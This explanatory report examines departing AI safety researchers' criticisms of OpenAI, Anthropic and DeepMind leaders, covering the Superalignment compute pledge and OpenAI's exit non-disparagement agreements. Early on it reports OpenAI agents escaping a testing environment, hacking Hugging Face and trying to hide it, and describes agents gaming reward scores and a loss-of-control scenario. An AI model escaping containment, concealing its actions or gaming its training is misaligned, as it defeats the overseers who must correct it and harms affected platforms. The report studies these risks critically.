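# What departing AI safety researchers say against their former leaders' public reassurances

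## Who left, and what had their leaders promised?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are all working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Since early 2024, a series of researchers, most of whom worked on safety, have left these companies and said publicly that the companies took less care than their leaders claimed. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that most of the criticism concerns OpenAI.

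The companies now build chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over a long period. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a major AI platform. NDTV reported that many of the agents tried to hide what they had done. Several people who left that autumn cited the attack.

Their larger worry is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Inc. Russia reported a description of this by Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In his scenario, autonomous systems begin to decide the course of events, perhaps with access to critical infrastructure and computing power, and neither governments nor the developers can intervene effectively. He traces the danger to training, in which developers reward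 an agent for completing its task and the agent finds ways to raise its score, some of which bypass restrictions or exploit mistakes in the scoring. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He concedes that these figures are subjective, and there is no accepted model for calculating them.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it didn't have "a solution for steering and controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", meaning one far beyond human ability (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Three years later Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers still had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". So the departing researchers and their former employers largely agree that alignment is unsolved,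 but they disagree about whether the companies are behaving carefully enough in the meantime.

Much of the research has to happen inside the companies, because they hold the most capable models, the computers that run them and the records of what the models did. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2024, wrote on leaving that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this work. Outsiders need the companies' permission, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, conduct only a limited inquiry, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said his colleagues were also motivated by a belief that no rival would act as responsibly as they would,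 so they wanted to get there first. Researchers who resign lose their access and no longer know first-hand what the company is doing.

### What the leaders offered

In this report, a remedy is a measure that an executive publicly offers as a way to keep advanced AI under control. The companies have offered six.

- Compute for alignment research. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on July 5, 2023, when the company set up its Superalignment team to learn how to control AI much smarter than people.
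- Iterative deployment. OpenAI releases models in steps, watches for faults and tightens its safeguards, a method that David Robinson, a departing member of its safety team, summed up in October 2026 as "looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response", in the essay that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported.
- A written safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each level requires. Anthropic once had a written pledge to "halt the development of its models if it fails to control their risks", in the paraphrase of The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), which reported on September 9, 2026 that the company had removed it.
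- Government regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for it in May 2023, and Anthropic presents its people as the ones who "actively want regulation to reduce the risks", in the words of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, a critic of the company's draft bill (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*).
- Oversight by a board. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to remove the chief executive and used it in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and in March 2024 he regained his board seat after an investigation found that his "conduct did not mandate removal", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounted.
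- Outside evaluators. These are organisations independent of the developer, such as METR or the nonprofit Redwood Research, that examine its models or safety practices. "We are committed to embedding external assessors," OpenAI's research leaders wrote on October 9, 2026, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced.

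The compute pledge is the only one of these promises with both a number and a time limit. The others concern institutions and working habits, so it is harder to tell when a company has broken them.

The leaders' tone has also changed. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said it "would be very bad" if the companies treated the next four years like the last four, and he called for shared safety standards, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A fair comparison is therefore between each departing researcher's statement and what the company's leaders had said by that date.

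### Who left

Thirteen people account for most of the public criticism between February 2024 and October 2026. Ten of them left OpenAI, where seven resigned and three were dismissed. The other three resigned from other organizations.

| Name | Company and role | Left | How | Worked on safety? | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, Superalignment researcher | February 2024 | Resigned | Yes | Likened OpenAI to the Titanic |
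| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | April 2024 | Resigned | Yes | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around AGI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, head of alignment | May 2024 | Resigned | Yes | Products came before safety; his team lacked compute |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Resigned | Yes, on policy | No company is ready for AGI |
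| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher | November 2024 | Resigned | Yes | Companies race although none has solved alignment |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | February 2026 | Resigned | Accounts differ | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | February 2026 | Resigned | Yes | Values rarely govern actions under pressure |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, alignment researcher | June 2026 | Resigned | Yes | Pentagon contract lacks binding limits |
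| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI, pretraining researcher | September 2026 | Resigned | No | Companies gamble with lives in a race to superintelligence |
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI, safety researcher | October 2026 | Dismissed | Yes | OpenAI punished him for raising concerns |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety researcher | October 2026 | Dismissed | Yes | OpenAI objected to his contact with outside safety groups |
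| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, safety researcher | October 2026 | Dismissed | Yes | Development is too fast; staff fear speaking up |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, head of transparency work on the safety team | October 2026 | Resigned | Yes | Trial and error guarantees failures |

By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. They included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom the company reportedly fired over alleged leaks. The best-known of the eight, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and co-led the Superalignment team with Leike. Unlike the rest, he used his farewell post to express confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", as *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*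 lists him among those who quit over the handling of safety research, but his farewell post does not support that, and his departure alone does not show that he had a complaint.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from very large amounts of data. He can speak about how his colleagues talked and how the companies build models, but he did not run safety tests or compete for a safety team's budget. It is less clear whether Hitzig counts as a safety researcher. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* groups her with researchers who built safety guardrails, while Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls her only a researcher. Her complaint was about advertising and the manipulation of users, not loss of control.

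Turner studied alignment for more than two years, but he quit because Google agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. He told NDTV that he might have stayed a few more months without that deal (*Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*). Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, also resigned over military contracts, not fears of an AI catastrophe. Entrepreneur noted that Sharma's letter did not specify why he was leaving. Including these people in a count of "safety resignations" makes it less clear what the count measures.

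The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the three dismissals to October 1, 2026. OpenAI says that Korbak, Balesni and Wang broke its rules on sensitive information. They reject this and say they never shared confidential material outside the company. Unlike the ten who resigned, they did not choose to leave, and a dismissed employee has a personal reason to contest the employer's account.

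### Four ways to contradict a reassurance

A departing researcher can deny a leader's factual claim, report that the company broke a pledge, say that leaders hold different views in private, or predict that a remedy will fail, and may do several of these in one resignation post. Leike reported that his team had struggled for compute, which relates to a pledge, and he also doubted that OpenAI was on course to solve the problems ahead, which is a forecast. Evidence that settles one of these claims may not settle the other.

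When someone denies a fact, documents can often settle the matter. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In February 2025 he co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles, which no longer prohibited uses in weapons and surveillance. He then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Anyone can compare the old and new texts. If the prohibitions are gone, Hassabis could defend his remark only by saying that "principles" meant something broader than the published list.

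A claim about motives is much harder to check. OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising concerns, and Korbak believes that it did. He also says, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company put nothing in writing. The internal investigation file would help in checking OpenAI's motive, as would a comparison with employees who handled information in the same way but had raised no concerns.

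A half-dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that the team never received the compute OpenAI had promised. Their agreement deserves weight, even though they are anonymous. But the pledge was worded as a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. To establish whether OpenAI broke the pledge, an auditor would need to know how much compute that was and how much of it went to alignment research, and OpenAI holds both figures.

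In his best-known charge, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "will couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Messages from the time, meeting minutes, sworn testimony or matching accounts from several colleagues could confirm this. Within days, posts that Nolan quoted gave the charge partial support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

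Those posts are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that executives hide it, because the companies have also published warnings about the danger. OpenAI mentioned "human extinction" in its 2023 announcement, and Anthropic gave 94 of the 335 pages in its share prospectus to warnings, including one about an existential threat, according to NDTV. Proving that a particular executive hid the fear would require a private estimate and a milder public one from about the same time.

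Robinson argues that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. This is a prediction, so company documents can't settle it. The Hugging Face attack fits his forecast, but defenders of the method also expect faults and rely on correcting them. Distinguishing the two views would take several years of incident records, with an agreed measure of how severe each incident was and how long the developer took to contain it. If Robinson is right, severity should rise despite the fixes.

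The drawback of that test is that its most convincing result would be an irreversible failure. Robinson therefore points to nuclear power, an industry that already plans for rare disasters. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants' layers of backup, so that a single human mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. The comparison provides evidence before a disaster happens, but how much depends on whether engineers can foresee AI failures as well as they can foresee reactor failures.

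## Did the Superalignment team get the computing power it was promised?

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The usual alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. OpenAI expected this method to stop working once models became too capable for people to supervise reliably.

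The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, and then to run it on "vast amounts of compute". To do this, the researchers needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to assess. They also wanted to automate the search for problematic behaviour, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether their techniques would detect the misalignment. Almost all of this work requires training or running large models, so the team's supply of chips would largely determine which experiments it could do.

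### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the pledge twice in its announcement of the Superalignment team. In the summary at the top, it introduced the team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the 20% figure, added the words "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as "superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute".

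OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", which excludes anything it bought later. It's unclear whether the phrase covers only chips that were already running or also chips on order, which would make the promised amount larger. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI published no schedule for providing the computing power before then.

OpenAI pledged the 20% for a narrower purpose than safety in general. It wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. On a plain reading, compute spent on stopping ChatGPT from giving offensive answers would not count towards the 20%.

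Leike and Sutskever published the announcement under their names, so they share responsibility for its ambiguities. Leike also helped spread a looser version of the promise. "20% of compute is not a small amount," he posted at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Anyone who saw only that post could have taken it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power for as long as the project lasted.

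The pledge also helped OpenAI hire and keep staff. The announcement ended by urging machine-learning experts to switch to alignment and apply for a job. In April 2026 the New Yorker journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman, and *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quoted it at length. They reported that Altman had talked about endowing a prize but began to argue for an in-house team instead in the spring of 2023. They valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, and Leike told them it "was a pretty effective retention tool."

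### Leike's resignation

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on May 17, 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that these disagreements had pushed him to a "breaking point" (quoted in Palazzolo, *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*).

Jan Leike's complaint about compute was fairly modest. He wrote that "over the past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which made the research harder and harder to finish. He gave no figures and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* later said he had claimed that the company broke its commitment, but that accusation came from other people.

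Leike's most quoted charge was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This concerns the whole company, so a shortage of chips in one team supports it only if the chips went to products instead. According to Palazzolo, Leike also felt that the team had too little say over the company's work. She described the team as a check on the researchers developing OpenAI's AI, but the 2023 announcement gave it research goals and no power over anyone else's projects.

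Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's employees to act "with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing", and said he believed they could change the culture. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into wider research. The company told the roughly 25 people remaining on the team that it was reassigning them.

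Sutskever had in practice left the team months earlier. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then said publicly that he regretted it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), cites people who said Sutskever never returned to work after Altman came back. They said he had no access to the team's work after that November and played no part in directing it. In their view, the team had lost the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about compute.

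Some observers saw a case for ending the separate team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasted the new arrangement with keeping the researchers "cloistered", though he conceded that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Alignment researchers who sit among the people building the models may find it easier to influence that work. But the change also made the pledge harder to track, because once OpenAI had spread the team's members across the company, no single group could compare its budget with the promised 20% and say how much had arrived.

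### What the team received

According to the half-dozen people who told Kahn that OpenAI had not kept the pledge, the team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and its share never came close to 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects, called "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

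The refusals rule out an innocent explanation that the team used little compute because it asked for little. They don't show that OpenAI treated the team worse than other teams, since a company short of chips turns down many requests, and Kahn's sources did not say how often other teams got what they asked for.

The team did some of its work. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

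All six sources agreed that the team received nothing close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Five said the problems grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but the sixth disagreed and said the team had faced them from the start. If the five are right, the team may have lost its chips partly because it lost Sutskever's protection, or because he had fallen out with Altman. If the sixth is right, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

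In The New Yorker's investigation, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One of the team's researchers said, in a passage thezvi quoted, that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew summarised the finding in the same way. The age of the chips matters because a team with a fair number of old ones may still be unable to train a large model in a reasonable time.

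Some of these four people may also be among Kahn's half-dozen sources, because the team was small and both groups spoke anonymously. The two articles are therefore not fully independent confirmation of each other, but they were published nearly two years apart and agree on the size of the gap. The researchers also believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI denies this, and The New Yorker reports the denial after that claim, not after the estimate of 1% to 2%.

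Leike took the matter to Murati, according to the same investigation. She told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. If the report is accurate, a senior executive knew the team was getting less than the public announcement had led people to expect, and defended the shortfall instead of denying it.

### How Altman and Brockman replied

Altman first responded by thanking Leike for his contributions. Palazzolo observed that Altman "didn't take the bait". Altman then published a longer reply with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which opened with more thanks and then discussed the company's approach to safety.

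They gave a substantive answer about priorities. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and they wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This in effect confirmed the disagreement Leike had described. The Superalignment team existed because its founders thought that techniques that worked on current models would fail on much smarter ones. If so, testing current models more thoroughly does not solve the problem.

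The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Leike and Sutskever wrote in 2023 that researchers could use "today's models to study many of these problems empirically". Both sides believed in experiments but differed over how much of the company's effort should go to dangers that current models did not yet pose.

In response to the charge that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They accepted that it needed to do more, but neither admitted nor denied that products had come first.

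They did not answer the complaint about compute, gave no figure for what the team had received, and didn't mention the 20%. A company may have commercial reasons to hide its compute budget from rivals, so their silence doesn't prove the sources were right. But OpenAI could have given only a percentage, from which rivals would have learned little about the total.

### What Altman said the pledge meant

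On August 1, 2024, Altman posted about giving the US AI Safety Institute early access to OpenAI's next major model. "As we said last july", he wrote, OpenAI would devote "at least 20%" of its compute to "safety efforts across the entire company". Dataconomy (2024) reproduced the text.

Altman's statement did not quite match OpenAI's announcement the previous July. He was right that the company had never reserved the compute for one team, since it had said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI expected them to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and it had listed the safety of current products as separate work. By replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "safety efforts", Altman allowed OpenAI to count work it was already doing and paying for before the pledge.

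Altman also left out the words "secured to date" and "over the next four years". Without them, the sentence appears to promise a fifth of all the company's compute, with no end date. The Decoder read it that way, reporting that Altman had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Ten days before his post, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) had used equally loose wording when they asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. In its written answer, OpenAI again limited the pledge to compute it "had secured", spoke of "a multi-year period", and insisted that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company.

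The restated pledge is weaker than the original in purpose but, if one takes Altman's post literally, far larger in amount, so OpenAI could keep either pledge while breaking the other.

What OpenAI counts as "safety" therefore matters a great deal. Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew reported. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied: "That's not, like, a thing." One spokesperson's remark is poor evidence about a research budget, but it raises doubt about who received the Superalignment team's share of the compute after May 2024.

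### A worked example

The size of the promise depends heavily on how fast a company's compute grows. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year of a pledge like OpenAI's, and its total triples every year. The table shows how much compute each reading of the pledge would require, with the share of that year's total in brackets.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
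|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's whole compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

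The company could describe any of these as "20% of compute", yet the largest total is 40 times the smallest. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the Superalignment team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute at the end.

Now suppose the invented company gives its alignment team between 1% and 2% of all its compute, the range in the New Yorker's report. In the first year the team gets 1 to 2 units, much less than the 5 it would get under an even spread or the 20 that a more generous reading requires. But that amount would fit a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the fourth year.

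If the team kept the same share for all four years, it would end up with 40 to 80 units, two to four times the 20 units needed under the strictest reading of "secured to date". The team could also reach 20 units with slower growth than in the example. At a steady 2% share, the company's compute would have to grow by about two-thirds a year.

The figure of 1% to 2% therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal pledge. The Superalignment team lasted only ten months, and OpenAI could still say that other teams were using the rest of the compute on superintelligence alignment, or would do so before July 2027.

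The evidence about what people inside OpenAI thought the pledge meant is stronger, and it counts against the company. In the example, 20 units are only 0.5% of the compute available over the four years. Murati reportedly called the pledge unrealistic, which she would have had little reason to do if she thought it meant so small a share. Leike would hardly have described that share as "not a small amount", and his researchers would not have compared their budget with a threshold of 20%. Murati's remark comes from the New Yorker's account of a private exchange, so it carries less weight than a document would, but it fits the other evidence. The strict reading would also mean that OpenAI recruited researchers with a promise that committed it to very little computing power.

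Thezvi is harsher, calling the promise "massively broken". He focuses more on people's reliance on the promise than on the exact figures. OpenAI volunteered the commitment, people acted on it, and an executive then told them it had never been realistic. This is a reasonable standard for a public promise, since researchers deciding where to work could not inspect OpenAI's accounts. By that standard, OpenAI failed the team, regardless of what other groups in the company may have spent.

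In 2026 OpenAI put a 20% compute cost on its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This 20% is separate from the one pledged in 2023. Monitoring means watching models for bad behaviour, while the pledge was for research into aligning systems that did not yet exist. Under Altman's wording of August 2024, OpenAI could count the monitoring towards the pledge, but the original wording supports this much less.

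OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, called for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people and for shared safety standards among developers. It did not commit any share of the company's compute to safety research. The four years OpenAI gave itself in 2023 end in July 2027.

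## Were people who left OpenAI free to criticise it?

The half-dozen people who told Fortune in May 2024 about the Superalignment team's shortage of compute spoke anonymously. At the time, OpenAI was asking people who left to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned.

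### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. On his profile page on the discussion forum LessWrong, he wrote that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He told a reporter that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would act more responsibly as AGI came closer, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders. In these first statements, he was judging how people would behave in future and did not cite any particular decision or incident.

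Kokotajlo also refused to sign the exit agreement, expecting to lose his equity. A LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested that people who fund AI safety work should compensate him. Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion that the equity was hard to value but put it at "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to another user that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, an encyclopedia entry, values the equity at about $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

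"Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," he wrote. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and the idea of media attention scared him a bit. Refusing to sign spared him new confidentiality obligations, but he was still not completely free to speak because he had accepted others when he joined the company.

### How the exit agreement worked

Piper's (2024) Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the agreement on May 17, 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Five days later, Vox published a second report and copies of the documents. Together they show how OpenAI turned an ordinary-looking condition in its pay arrangements into a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

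OpenAI gave its staff a share of future profits through units in a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of the units normally vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. According to Vox, employees often got most of their expected pay as equity and assumed they would keep vested units, just as they would keep salary already paid.

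Under section 7.5(c) of the same agreement, anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims", or the company would cancel all their units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and the section didn't mention criticism. A recruit who read it closely would have had little reason to expect a ban on speaking. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could reject a simpler version written by the employee's own lawyer.

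Employees saw the full terms only when they resigned. In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The accompanying release had 25 numbered paragraphs and went far beyond a promise not to sue.

In paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A statement can be disparaging even if it is true, whereas defamation generally requires a false one. The paragraph had no end date, which is why Piper described it as a lifelong ban on criticism. The wording is slightly narrower than that. A former employee could argue that measured criticism was not calculated to do harm, but relying on that argument would have put their equity at risk.

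Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Those terms included the promise not to disparage OpenAI, so people who signed couldn't tell a journalist why they were declining to comment. Piper reported that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former staff said very little because of the agreement or because they had no complaints.

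An employee who broke these promises would owe damages, and OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs if it won. Both sides also agreed to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of before a judge or jury, with the loser generally paying the winner's legal fees. In return, the employee received only the equity that had already vested. Companies more often offer extra severance pay for such promises, so an employee who refuses loses that extra pay and not their past earnings.

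A short deadline made it harder for departing employees to refuse to sign the release. The company agreement allowed 60 days for signing, but the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review it, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", according to emails that Vox obtained.

OpenAI could also apply pressure by limiting who could sell their units. Because it was a private company, staff could normally sell only at occasional sales it arranged, known as tender offers, and the Aestas agreement let the company's manager choose who took part. When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new documents warning that if he didn't sign, he couldn't join future tender offers. That would have left him with units he couldn't sell.

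When Vox asked about this tactic, a spokesperson said former employees had been able to sell their equity at the same price "regardless of where they work". This reply covered people who joined a competitor, but the threat in the former employee's documents was against people who refused to sign.

The Aestas agreement also let OpenAI cancel the units of people it removed from the holding company. It could do this at its sole discretion if it decided in good faith that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox's sources feared that even if OpenAI gave up one form of retaliation, the agreement would leave it with others.

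Most former employees gave in and signed the non-disparagement agreements, Vox reported. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who signed about a year before the agreements became public, said he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder. Some people felt less constrained. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion in which former staff stated what they had signed, one person said they had assumed that OpenAI couldn't possibly mean to sue over true and reasonable statements. They had also sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with the work of the outside evaluator METR.

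The same former employee later received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual" in a statement to Vox. But the agreement could keep people quiet without being tested in court, because someone who doubted the clause still had to weigh the possible loss of millions of dollars against the benefit of making one public criticism.

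### What Altman's signature proves

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman went further on May 18, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and admitting that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He called this one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

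The documents that Vox published four days later carried the names of several executives.

| Document | Date | Signed for OpenAI by | Effect on vested units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas company agreement | April 10, 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancelled them unless the person signed a release of claims within 60 days |
| Exit letter | 2024 | Jason Kwon, general counsel, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Told the person about the 60-day condition |
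| General release | 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Let the person keep them in return for the promises on criticism and secrecy |

Altman formally approved the cancellation clause by signing the agreement 13 months before he said he hadn't known about it. His signature also makes it hard to blame human resources staff alone for the threat, since they were applying a rule he had approved.

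Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, which is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement. The agreement was a revision of an earlier one, and Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, so Altman may have signed it without studying the parts that lawyers had carried over. The clause also doesn't mention disparagement, so he could have read it and still not known that OpenAI was attaching a lifelong ban on criticism to the release.

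That last point is a weaker defence of Altman than it may seem, because his apology was about the cancellation of equity, which section 7.5(c) provides for. He could argue that he meant only the exit paperwork and didn't know how his staff were using the clause. Otherwise, either he signed the agreement without taking in what it said about vested units, or his statement was false.

Gizmodo favoured the second explanation, writing that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Vox, more cautiously, found it hard to understand how the executives could have signed without realising, and reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked about the contradiction. The signatures alone cannot settle whether Altman knew, though emails discussing the clause or sworn evidence from the lawyers who drafted it could. Even if he did not know, that affects how much weight his other reassurances deserve, because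 it means he could sincerely describe how his company treated its staff and be wrong.

The evidence against Kwon is stronger. The sentence about signing within 60 days appears in plain English in a short letter he signed in 2024. He told employees that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and that "the fact that it went this long before the catch is on me". His account puts the discovery around the time Kokotajlo resigned.

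Altman may well have been right that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity. Kokotajlo's case doesn't contradict this, because he left in April and his 60 days could not have run out by May 18. But OpenAI didn't need to cancel anyone's units to get the signatures it wanted, so the threat may have worked even if it was never carried out.

### The release of former staff

In his May 18 post, Altman invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him. A participant in simeon_c's discussion pointed out that the offer covered people who had signed but not people who had refused, such as Kokotajlo. It also required people who feared retaliation to identify themselves to the chief executive.

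OpenAI made a much better offer on May 22. It told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and releasing former employees from their existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to his encyclopedia entry.

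The exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee, meant that some people might still be barred from criticising the company. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how many there were. Vox pointed out at the time that the company also hadn't promised to let people sell their units regardless of whether they had signed or what they said about OpenAI.

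The secrecy clause made it hard to check whether OpenAI had released everyone else. One person in the *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* discussion had received a release but noticed that they still weren't allowed to say the original agreement had existed. They emailed human resources to ask for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed. Without that exchange, they would have been more hesitant to tell anyone they had been released.

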